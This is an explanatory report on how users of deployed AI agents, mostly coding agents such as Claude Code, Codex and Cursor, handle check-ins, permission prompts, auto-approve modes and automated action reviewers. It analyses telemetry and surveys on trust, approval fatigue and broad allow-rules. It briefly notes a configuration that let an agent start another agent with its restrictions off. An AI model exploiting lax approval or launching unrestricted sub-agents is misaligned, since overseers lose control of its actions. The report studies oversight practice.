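# User preferences for check-ins or uninterrupted autonomy in deployed AI agents

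## How do people supervise a working agent, and how is that measured?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, clicking through web pages or searching for sources. It uses what it finds to choose the next step. One request can take an agent a few seconds or most of an hour, and the product's designers must decide how often the agent stops to consult the user. A check-in is any moment when the agent stops and waits for its user.

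Companies now sell agents for programming, web browsing and research. Programmers adopted them first, so most of the evidence about check-ins concerns programmers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, software engineering made up nearly half of all agent actions on the public interface.

How often users want check-ins, how often they tolerate them, and whether check-ins help them are separate questions. A person can click through forty approvals without reading them and then say in a survey that approvals are important. Neither the clicks nor the survey answer shows whether the approvals prevented a mistake.

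### One task, from request to result

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to add a password reset page to a small online shop. The agent would read the shop's code and propose adding a database table, an email template and two pages. It would then stop for plan approval, in which the user accepts, edits or rejects the plan before the work starts. Reading the plan takes a few minutes, but changing direction at this stage takes little extra work because no code has been written.

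Once the work is under way, the agent starts showing permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one action, such as editing a file or running a command, before the agent takes it. Answering takes a second or two. The bigger problem is that the user has to be at the keyboard. If a prompt appears while the user is at lunch, the agent sits idle until they come back. Partway through, the agent finds two email services in the shop's settings and asks which one to use. This is a clarifying question, which an agent asks when the task or the best approach is unclear. It tends to take more thought than a permission prompt because the user has to remember or decide something.

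The agent starts all of these contacts, and the user starts the rest. The developer is watching the output, notices the agent rewriting the login page, which was not part of the request, and stops it. An interruption like this takes attention, because people can only interrupt work they are watching. Later the agent reports that the page is ready. The developer tries it, finds that the reset link fails for addresses with capital letters, and writes back to complain. Pushback like this (a correction, rejection or failure report sent after the agent has stopped) requires no watching, but by then the agent has done the work wrong and must redo it.

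In the final review, the developer reads the changed code and decides whether to keep it. For a large change, this may take more effort than any other contact with the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

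Permission prompts and clarifying questions also have different sources. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), a paper about an experimental coding agent, distinguishes stops that the surrounding software forces from stops that the language model initiates. A rule triggers a permission prompt whenever the agent tries to run a certain type of command, even if nothing is in doubt. A clarifying question depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Users can therefore turn off permission prompts with a setting, but they have much less direct control over how many questions they get.

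### From approving every action to approving none

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers a range of settings that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out in detail. The main ones are these:

| Setting | What the agent does without a permission prompt |
| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Reads and edits files, and runs common file commands such as copying or moving |
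| Plan | Reads and explores; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything, while a second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no such review |

Auto-approve here means any setting under which the agent acts without permission prompts. Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which an automated check replaces the user's approval. Even with permissions bypassed, the agent still stops in some cases, such as to ask clarifying questions or, unless the user turns that prompt off, before running commands that would delete critical directories. According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users who turn it on to avoid permission prompts get fewer questions too.

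Browser agents offer a similar range of supervision. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for an agent that works inside the user's browser: manual approval, automatic approval with a safety review of each action, and skipping all approvals. Limits that apply in every mode include a ban on purchases and a requirement for explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an equivalent agent that involves the user more at the start and end of a task. The user reviews a plan and presses a start button, and the agent may later hand over the tab so that the user can complete a payment.

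Research agents rarely use permission prompts because they mostly read. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes an agent that may ask clarifying questions, proposes a research plan for the user to edit, and then works while the user follows its progress or interrupts to change the focus. The agent can read from connected apps but does not write to them. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* also describes an editable plan, after which the user can leave the conversation and wait for a notification, which usually takes five to ten minutes.

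Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) provide a common vocabulary for all these arrangements in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treat it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Each of their five levels corresponds to a different role for the user, and they illustrate all five with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

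- An operator does the planning and most of the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when the user wants it to.
- A collaborator shares the plan and the labour with the agent, perhaps keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading, and can take over any part at any time.
- A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which comes back for preferences and expert advice. The user comments on the report but cannot edit it directly.
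- An approver hears from the agent only when it hits something it cannot resolve alone, such as a login screen, or needs a sign-off on a consequential step.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The term "approver" can be misleading because Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at the fourth of their five levels, where approvals are rare. Someone running Claude Code in Manual mode approves far more actions than that. Deep research products seem closest to the consultant role, at least until the user leaves the agent to work alone.

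*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles for risk classification and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Wu and colleagues tried the roles as survey options with pilot participants, but the options proved slow and difficult to interpret. The final survey instead asked for a rating from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work), so a 4 in that survey does not mean "approver".

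### What researchers count

Most usage studies count by turn or by session. A turn is the work an agent does from a user message until it next stops, and a session is a series of turns in one continuous conversation. Five measures recur across these studies.

Turn duration is the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic reports a median of about 45 seconds in Claude Code, and its researchers call the measure an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model shortens turns even when the user's trust in it hasn't changed, and more ambitious requests lengthen them. Interruptions also shorten turns, so a brief turn can mean a small job or a large one that went wrong.

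The share of sessions on auto-approve is the proportion in which the agent ran with no manual approval. A session doesn't count as auto-approve if edits run freely but commands still need manual approval, and a two-minute session counts as much as an all-day one.

Interruptions per turn is the fraction of turns in which the user stopped the agent, and questions per turn is the fraction in which the agent stopped to ask a question. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions, also measures pushback, using a language model to label each user message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these.

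Actions per user message is the average number of steps an agent takes for each message the user sends. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports an average of around ten, and about four turns in a typical session.

The choice of denominator matters a great deal. Suppose the password-reset session above had those typical proportions. It had four turns: the request, the answer about email services, the message after the interruption, and the complaint about capital letters. The agent took 40 actions. (Clicks on prompts and on the plan are not messages, so they don't start new turns.) A week later, the same developer turned on auto-approve and wrote a fuller request for a similar page. The agent again took 40 actions, and the developer again stopped it once, sent one correction, and accepted the result.

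| | Manual session | Auto-approve session |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Turns | 4 | 2 |
| Agent actions | 40 | 40 |
| Permission prompts | 16 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 1 | 1 |
| Actions per user message | 10 | 20 |
| Interruptions per action | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Interruptions per turn | 25% | 50% |
| Interruptions per session | 1 | 1 |

This developer's interruption rate has doubled per turn but has not changed per action or per session. The measured rate of auto-approve use also depends on the unit, because auto-approve covers half of the developer's sessions but only a third of the turns.

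The effect does not depend on the invented numbers. If a user has the same small chance *p* of stopping the agent at each action, the chance of an interruption during a turn of up to *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.5%, this is about 5% for turns of ten actions and nearly 10% for turns of twenty. A rising interruption rate per turn may therefore reflect closer supervision or only longer turns. The measure also leaves out refusals at permission prompts. The agent is already waiting at that point, so a refusal does not count as an interruption, though it may prevent the same mistake.

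### Where the numbers come from

People's observed preference is what they do with the options they have, while their stated preference is what they tell a researcher they want. Company telemetry, the usage data a product sends back to its maker, gives the broadest view of observed preference. Anthropic can follow every interactive Claude Code session from start to finish. But its researchers see only one company's products, and privacy rules keep them from reading the conversations, so they rely on Claude to classify what happened. In their checks on the public interface, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot observe what became of the work or ask users whether they got what they wanted.

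Public logs let outsiders examine the conversations themselves. The nearly 18,000 sessions that Baumann and colleagues analyse come from developers who installed a logging tool and published the results, so they are almost by definition early adopters. *AgentLogs* (2026) also criticises such logging for favouring successful outcomes, because developers submit the records along with finished code. This bias could be large. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their mean success rating of 73 out of 100 would drop to 59 if a further 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

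The *AgentLogs* dataset avoids the opt-in by collecting 635,886 sessions that the code-hosting site GitHub displays publicly. But nearly all of them involve a single agent that runs in the cloud, so they are a poor guide to how people supervise an agent at their own terminal. Public datasets can also overlap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, so agreement between those two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent datasets.

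Surveys can collect information that logs cannot, including what people would like an agent to do that no product yet offers. Of the 21 experienced engineers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. No permission setting corresponds exactly to "key milestones", so usage data could hardly have revealed this preference. However, respondents report their own behaviour from memory, and Wu and colleagues state that their frequencies reflect perceptions. It has also become harder to find honest respondents. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions. Those they discarded included 251 completed implausibly fast and five that identified themselves as bots or language models.

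Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether a check-in or a display helps, because the researcher decides who gets which version. They are usually small and somewhat removed from real work. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) randomly divided 20 participants into two groups and had them look for errors in ten recorded agent runs, shown either as ordinary logs or in a new visual format. This can show which format makes errors easier to find, but it provides little evidence of how long people would keep looking if they were checking their own code with a deadline that afternoon.

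### Why a default is weak evidence

Telemetry on permission settings can misrepresent what users prefer, because some users never change the default. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 insist on permission prompts, 20 insist on having none, and 60 never open the settings. If the product starts everyone with prompts, 20% of users will be on auto-approve. If it starts everyone without them, 80% will be, even though no one's preference has changed. This matters when interpreting Anthropic's auto-approve figures, which it gathered when Claude Code required manual approval by default. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode. An employer may also have fixed the setting, in which case it is not evidence of what the employee prefers.

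Switching away from a default is better evidence of a user's preference than keeping it, because switching requires the user to act. But a switch can also reflect how the product presents the choice. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code shows a finished plan, the first option both approves the plan and moves the session into auto mode, if that mode is available. In the data, a user who only wanted to approve the plan will look the same as one who wanted more autonomy. A company could separate habit from preference by randomly assigning new users different defaults and recording who switches, in which direction, and whether they switch back.

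## Do users hand over longer work with fewer interruptions as they gain experience?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced Claude Code users switch off permission prompts more often than beginners do. It also reports that they stop the agent in a larger share of turns, which suggests that experience doesn't simply make people more relaxed. The paper is the main source of data on how users' behavior changes with experience.

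Anthropic analyzed interactive Claude Code sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, measuring experience by the number of sessions each person had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran roughly 20% of them on full auto-approve, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The interruption rate may level off among the heaviest users, but the estimates for that group are too uncertain to confirm this.

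Anthropic interprets the two trends as one change in how people supervise agents. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that they may also be better at judging when to step in, and concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight.

An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The data don't show whether those users were watching closely and saw nothing wrong or were away from the screen.

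Anthropic sees a related pattern on its public interface, where people had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, but it cannot measure how long people there have been using the product. The difference could also arise because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, regardless of the user's experience.

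### What a rise from 5% to 9% amounts to

If an interruption in one turn has no effect on the others, a typical four-turn session with a 5% chance of interruption per turn has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, chance of at least one interruption. At 9% per turn, the chance is 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31%, so experienced users would still get through roughly two sessions in three without stopping the agent.

Turn length could even reverse the comparison. The table below assumes, for illustration, that a beginner's turns average one minute.

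| | Beginner | Experienced user, turns of equal length | Experienced user, turns twice as long |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Four-turn sessions with an interruption | 19% | 31% | 31% |
| Interruptions per 100 minutes of agent work | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |

Experienced users interrupt less often per minute of work than beginners only if their turns are more than 1.8 times as long. Anthropic plots turn length against calendar date rather than user tenure, so its curves don't show how the two groups' turn lengths compare.

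The spread of auto-approve is also unlikely to explain the whole rise. Suppose all sessions had the same number of turns, and manual and auto-approve sessions each had a fixed interruption rate regardless of the user. For the overall rate to be 5% when 20% of sessions use auto-approve and 9% when 40% do, the rate would have to be 1% in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approve sessions. It makes sense for auto-approve sessions to have the higher rate, because refusals at permission prompts don't count as interruptions, but a twenty-fold gap would be surprising. Experienced users probably also stop the agent more often under the same setting, perhaps because they give it harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic raises. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show how much each factor contributes.

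### The longest turns and the "deployment overhang"

Anthropic's evidence that people hand over longer work comes from the very longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. At four turns per session, a turn above that percentile occurs about once in 250 sessions. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

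Anthropic attributes the flat median to user growth. New users are less likely to give the agent full latitude, so they could offset the longer turns of people who are gaining experience. That may be right, but the median would also stay flat if nobody's habits changed.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause, because turn length would then jump at each launch. It says other factors must contribute, such as heavy users building trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It offers two possible reasons for the later dip. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

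Later data from other companies' developers complicate the argument about smoothness. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from clients of Jellyfish, an analytics vendor. In spring 2026, the longest turns on Claude Opus 4.6 held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes. The release of Opus 4.7 produced a jump, but most of it didn't last. Its longest turns spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. The steady Opus 4.6 figures may matter more, because the longest turns should have lengthened if trust built up month after month on an unchanged model.

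However, Jellyfish's durations include idle time. In one of the long runs Jellyfish examined, the agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process. A long turn may therefore reflect slow tests more than the user's trust in the agent. Jellyfish Research also suggests that users need time to discover what a new model can do. If so, turn length could rise gradually even after a sudden improvement in capability.

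Anthropic concludes from trends in its own data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an AI research nonprofit, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is human working time and its own is the agent's running time. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences.

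The gap between these figures is weak evidence that users are holding back. If an agent does five hours of human work in 40 minutes, a 40-minute turn is already a very large handover. At a 50% success rate, half of such attempts fail, which is a good reason to break a job into smaller pieces. Many users may also have only small jobs, such as fixing a typo, that don't need an hour of autonomy. To demonstrate an overhang, researchers would have to give users longer turns on tasks they already have and check that the results were no worse.

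### Could the curves rise without growing trust?

Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approve as suggesting a steady accumulation of trust. Several other processes could produce a similar curve.

Permission prompts were on by default, so the average share of work done without them could rise gradually even if each user turned them off just once, at a different time. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users configuring the product to suit them. Users may also turn off prompts because they are tired of clicking, even if they trust the agent no more than before.

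The share of users on auto-approve may also rise with experience because the people who stay differ from those who leave. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 always use auto-approve and 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second go on to run 750 sessions, the share on auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% (10 of the 25 remaining users), even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

Users who reached 750 sessions probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, at most five months after anyone in the tenure sample had signed up, so reaching 750 sessions took about five sessions a day, including weekends, and permission prompts took up far more of these users' time. Developers also seem to differ in how much freedom they like to give. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers reported granting varied much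 more between people than between activities.

Finally, the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effects of when people joined and which model they used. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had joined months earlier, while the beginners include people from the surge of sign-ups in January and February, who may have different jobs and habits. The most experienced users' recent sessions also ran on newer models than their early ones, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February. Someone may have used auto-approve more at session 700 than at session 10 because the agent had improved, in which case a beginner using the newer model might do the same.

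Records that follow the same people over time could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different history.

| If the cause is | Then the records of individual users should show |
| :--- | :--- |
| Growing trust | Auto-approve spreading gradually, perhaps from small tasks to larger ones, and falling back after a bad failure |
| A one-time settings change | A jump from almost no auto-approve to almost all, then little movement |
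| Committed users staying | Those who eventually reach 750 sessions already near 40% in their first 50 |
| Better models | Beginners and experienced users increasing together after a release |

Anthropic must link each user's sessions to count them, so it could run these comparisons. The most useful one would compare the early and late sessions of people who reached 750 sessions. It should also report interruptions per minute of agent work. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default on most individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. People who join now start without permission prompts, so their sessions can't extend the February curve.

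### Longer runs and fewer messages inside Anthropic

Anthropic's data on its own employees fit the idea that users hand over longer work and intervene less as they gain experience better than its customer data do. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, the success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled. Claude rated both the difficulty of the tasks and its own success.

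This decline is consistent with the rising interruption rate among customers. If users interrupt 9% of turns, a session would need about 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions. Unless employees' sessions are that long, "interventions" must include more than stopping the agent mid-turn, and may include ordinary follow-up messages. A person could make fewer corrections overall while making more of them mid-turn.

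An earlier study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), shows a similar trend across 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the average longest unbroken run of agent actions in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of user messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task complexity also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so easier tasks do not explain the longer runs.

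However, these comparisons are between different dates, and much else changed at the company over that time. The models improved, and building new features rose from 14% to 37% of usage. Neither study reports whether the employees who had used the agent longest supervised it least.

The interviews in the staff study address that question more directly because people described their own history. Many of the 53 engineers and researchers said they had moved from simple tasks to more complex ones. One compared it to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes, then on routes where the last mile was unfamiliar, and eventually for the daily commute. This is one person's account of the growing trust that Anthropic infers from its customer curves. But the interviewees were not anonymous, and they were recalling how they came to rely on their employer's product.

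Even among these employees, more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some took this to mean the work needed no checking, while others allowed for light oversight. Employees tended to hand over work that was easy to verify or low in stakes and kept most high-level design for themselves, although many expected this division to change as models improved.

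### Long-standing chat users hand over less

In Anthropic's chat product, Claude.ai, more experienced users tend to collaborate more closely with Claude. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were more likely to work on a task through repeated exchanges with Claude and much less likely to give it a directive and leave the rest to it. This contradicted Anthropic's hypothesis from the year before that more experienced users would automate more.

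Claude also judged their conversations successful more often, by about 5 percentage points. Their choice of tasks explained some of the difference, which shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for model, type of use and country. So a lack of skill does not explain why these users kept going back and forth with Claude. The data do not show whether the extra exchanges caused the better results.

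One possible reason this differs from the Claude Code curves is that sending another message in chat takes little effort when the user is already there reading the answer. Experienced users may also have moved the work they want to hand over out of chat. *Learning curves* reports that coding tasks were moving from Claude.ai to more automated use through Anthropic's developer interface, which includes Claude Code. If the same people iterate in chat and delegate in Claude Code, data from either product alone would capture only part of their behaviour.

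Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison has the same weakness as the one for Claude Code. People who joined early may be more technical, and those who tried Claude and gave up do not appear in the data. Anthropic also reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, the average Claude.ai user gave the model slightly more autonomy, while requests became simpler and many casual users joined. Average autonomy can therefore rise because newcomers make simple requests, such as asking for sports scores, even if no one has learned to trust the model with harder work.

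### Evidence from Codex, Cursor and Copilot

Most of the evidence on tenure comes from Anthropic's reports on its own product, Claude Code, and some of it covers Anthropic's own staff. The company has an interest in showing that people come to trust the product. It also publishes results that contradict its expectations, as in *Learning curves*, but outsiders cannot rerun the tenure analysis. Reports on other coding tools also come mostly from their makers, and they group users in ways that don't isolate tenure.

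OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex, show people requesting much larger pieces of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of users with personal accounts made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% between the same two months.

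These figures show change over calendar time, during a half-year in which the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold. Johnston and colleagues mention both better models and users' growing experience with assigning tasks, but the data cannot separate their effects. The "at least one request" measure also rises when people simply use the product more. If 1% of all requests are eight-hour jobs, someone who sends 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of including one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use could account for part of the rise, which is probably too large for it to explain fully.

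Codex users also seem to make their biggest request first. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take a person over an hour. Users may hand over a large job and then direct the agent through smaller refinements, so handing over longer work doesn't necessarily mean less contact overall.

The use of several agents at once is another reason to doubt that experienced users actively monitor them. In one week of June 2026, about 64% of Codex users with personal accounts never ran two agents at the same time, compared with only about 11% of OpenAI's own staff. Nearly 29% of the staff ran five or more at once at some point that week. A person running five agents cannot watch each of them closely, so if experienced users move in this direction, they will have to rely on notifications, the agents' questions or reviewing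 the finished work.

Cursor, the company behind a code editor with a built-in agent, reports a similar divide. In its most engaged group of users, 86.6% started a conversation while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile. But Cursor defines these groups by how much text its models process for each user. Running agents in parallel increases that total, so heavy users will tend to run them in parallel almost by definition. Some heavy users may also be new to Cursor, so the groups don't separate experienced users from new ones.

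Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, summarises a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by the economist Suproteem Sarkar. Developers' acceptance rate for the agent's edits rose by about 6% with each standard deviation of additional work experience. More experienced developers were also more likely to plan before generating code. Schulz suggests that they may be better at judging the agent's output or at giving it well-defined tasks. The result concerns skill more than tenure with the tool, since an experienced developer can be new to Cursor.

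One small study followed the same people over time and found a partial move away from autonomy. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers who use screen readers took a tutorial on GitHub Copilot and did a programming task, then used Copilot in their regular work for two weeks. In Copilot's chat panel, Ask mode answered questions and suggested code, Edit mode changed files, and Agent mode planned and carried out several steps, including running commands.

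During the first task, participants used Agent mode the most and Ask mode the least. Two weeks later, 12 of the 15 who returned said they often used Ask mode, 10 said Agent mode and 5 said Edit mode. Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to a growing desire for control. One participant liked to discuss a plan in Ask mode before letting Copilot touch any files. Another worried that Agent mode would make too many changes. A third found it slow and wasteful because it searched files when the participant already knew which ones mattered. A fourth often used Agent mode, but only to write code, and preferred to run commands personally.

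The two measurements are not equivalent, because the first counted how often people used each mode on an assigned task, right after a tutorial that encouraged them to try unfamiliar features, while the second asked which modes they used frequently in their own work. Reviewing changes also takes these programmers more effort than most, since a screen reader presents code line by line and they cannot skim it. During the first task, they spent almost 12 minutes on average reviewing Copilot's responses, more than on any other activity. Two weeks is also short compared with the months in Anthropic's data. Still, two-thirds of those who returned reported using Agent mode frequently, so most had added a more cautious way of working without giving up the autonomous one.

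## Do users switch off permission prompts because they want autonomy or because they are tired of clicking?

Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate in March 2026, and by August Anthropic was reporting 97%. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

Developers who turn off prompts say they do so because they trust the agent or because they are tired of clicking. The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for growing trust, though no one has measured how much each contributes to the decision. Many users also seem to want the agent to keep working without them, but within limits.

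### What a 97% approval rate can show

Most commands a coding agent tries to run are harmless, such as running tests or listing files, and a careful reader would approve them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's Codex that has a second agent, instead of the user, review risky-looking actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own staff, 720 would have triggered a permission prompt, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of those, or 99%. Cursor has a similar automated check, which blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak).

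Claude Code's users approve actions at about the same rate as two automated reviewers built to catch dangerous ones. The comparison is rough because the three products send different actions for review, but it means a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness.

It isn't proof of care either. Let *b* be the share of prompts that a user ought to refuse, *c* the share of those bad prompts that the user does refuse, and *f* the share of acceptable prompts that the user refuses anyway, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach. The approval rate is then 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*. Very different users can arrive at the same number, as these three invented ones do:

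| Per 1,000 prompts | Reads everything | Skims | Refuses mostly on taste |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Prompts the user ought to refuse | 30 | 100 | 5 |
| Bad prompts refused | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Acceptable prompts refused | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Share of bad prompts caught | 100% | 30% | 20% |

To tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which prompts were bad, and ordinary usage data don't include that.

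The increase from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Refusals more than halved, which could be a sign of deepening habit, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. The trend of users exempting routine commands from approval should have pushed the approval rate down, because the remaining prompts should be riskier on average.

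### Why plans get more scrutiny

Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate as a sign that users examine plans more closely than individual commands. That seems right, because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives while changing course is still easy. Users also see far fewer plans than permission prompts.

Even users who read permission prompts carefully often struggle to tell what a command will do, which leaves them little basis for refusing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

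The two rejection rates aren't fully comparable, though. Some users probably reject a plan just to ask for a change, and many people who see plans chose the Plan setting, so they expected to read one. A high rejection rate also doesn't show that users catch the bad plans. To find that out, someone would have to plant flawed plans and count how many users notice.

The same person can do one kind of review carefully and rush through another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

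### How users get rid of prompts

In June 2026, when manual approval was still Claude Code's default, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, a line in the settings that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command that starts a programming-language interpreter such as Python. (It isn't entirely clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those with rules.) Anthropic considers the interpreter rules essentially the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users at OpenAI also allowed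 any command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its restrictions off.

Users also have quicker ways to avoid prompts. About 62% of users had either used Claude Code's bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 62% figure is a loose measure because it includes people who clicked "don't ask again" for a single harmless command. The 25% figure measures how people start work, although a few very heavy users could account for much of it.

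All of these users changed the default, so they clearly wanted fewer prompts. It is less clear whether they trusted the agent. A developer might allow all Python commands out of confidence in the agent, or to stop a prompt that had already appeared 20 times that morning.

Developers who bypass prompts may still be cautious. Some run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, but Anthropic doesn't report how many bypassed sessions ran in one. Sandboxes also reduce prompts, because the agent needs approval only for actions that reach outside. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms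 run in the sandbox.

### What users say about their reasons

Users complained early on about having to click through prompts. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) quotes a GitHub Copilot user who compared clicking "Continue" to a full-time job.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of users' reasons. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect this is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

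Several interviewees had become less careful but didn't mention any increase in trust. One had worried about permissions at first, then kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. But one interviewee who found the requests exhausting still paid attention to each one.

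Trust also matters. Among the survey respondents, 57.0% were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a smaller study, found a more one-sided result. Of the 16 people screened, 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. In the experiment that followed, participants chose "Always Allow" more often in a new system that limited each approval to a specific scope, such as particular files. Sixteen people are too few to generalise from, but their behaviour is consistent with users wanting fewer prompts while keeping some limits.

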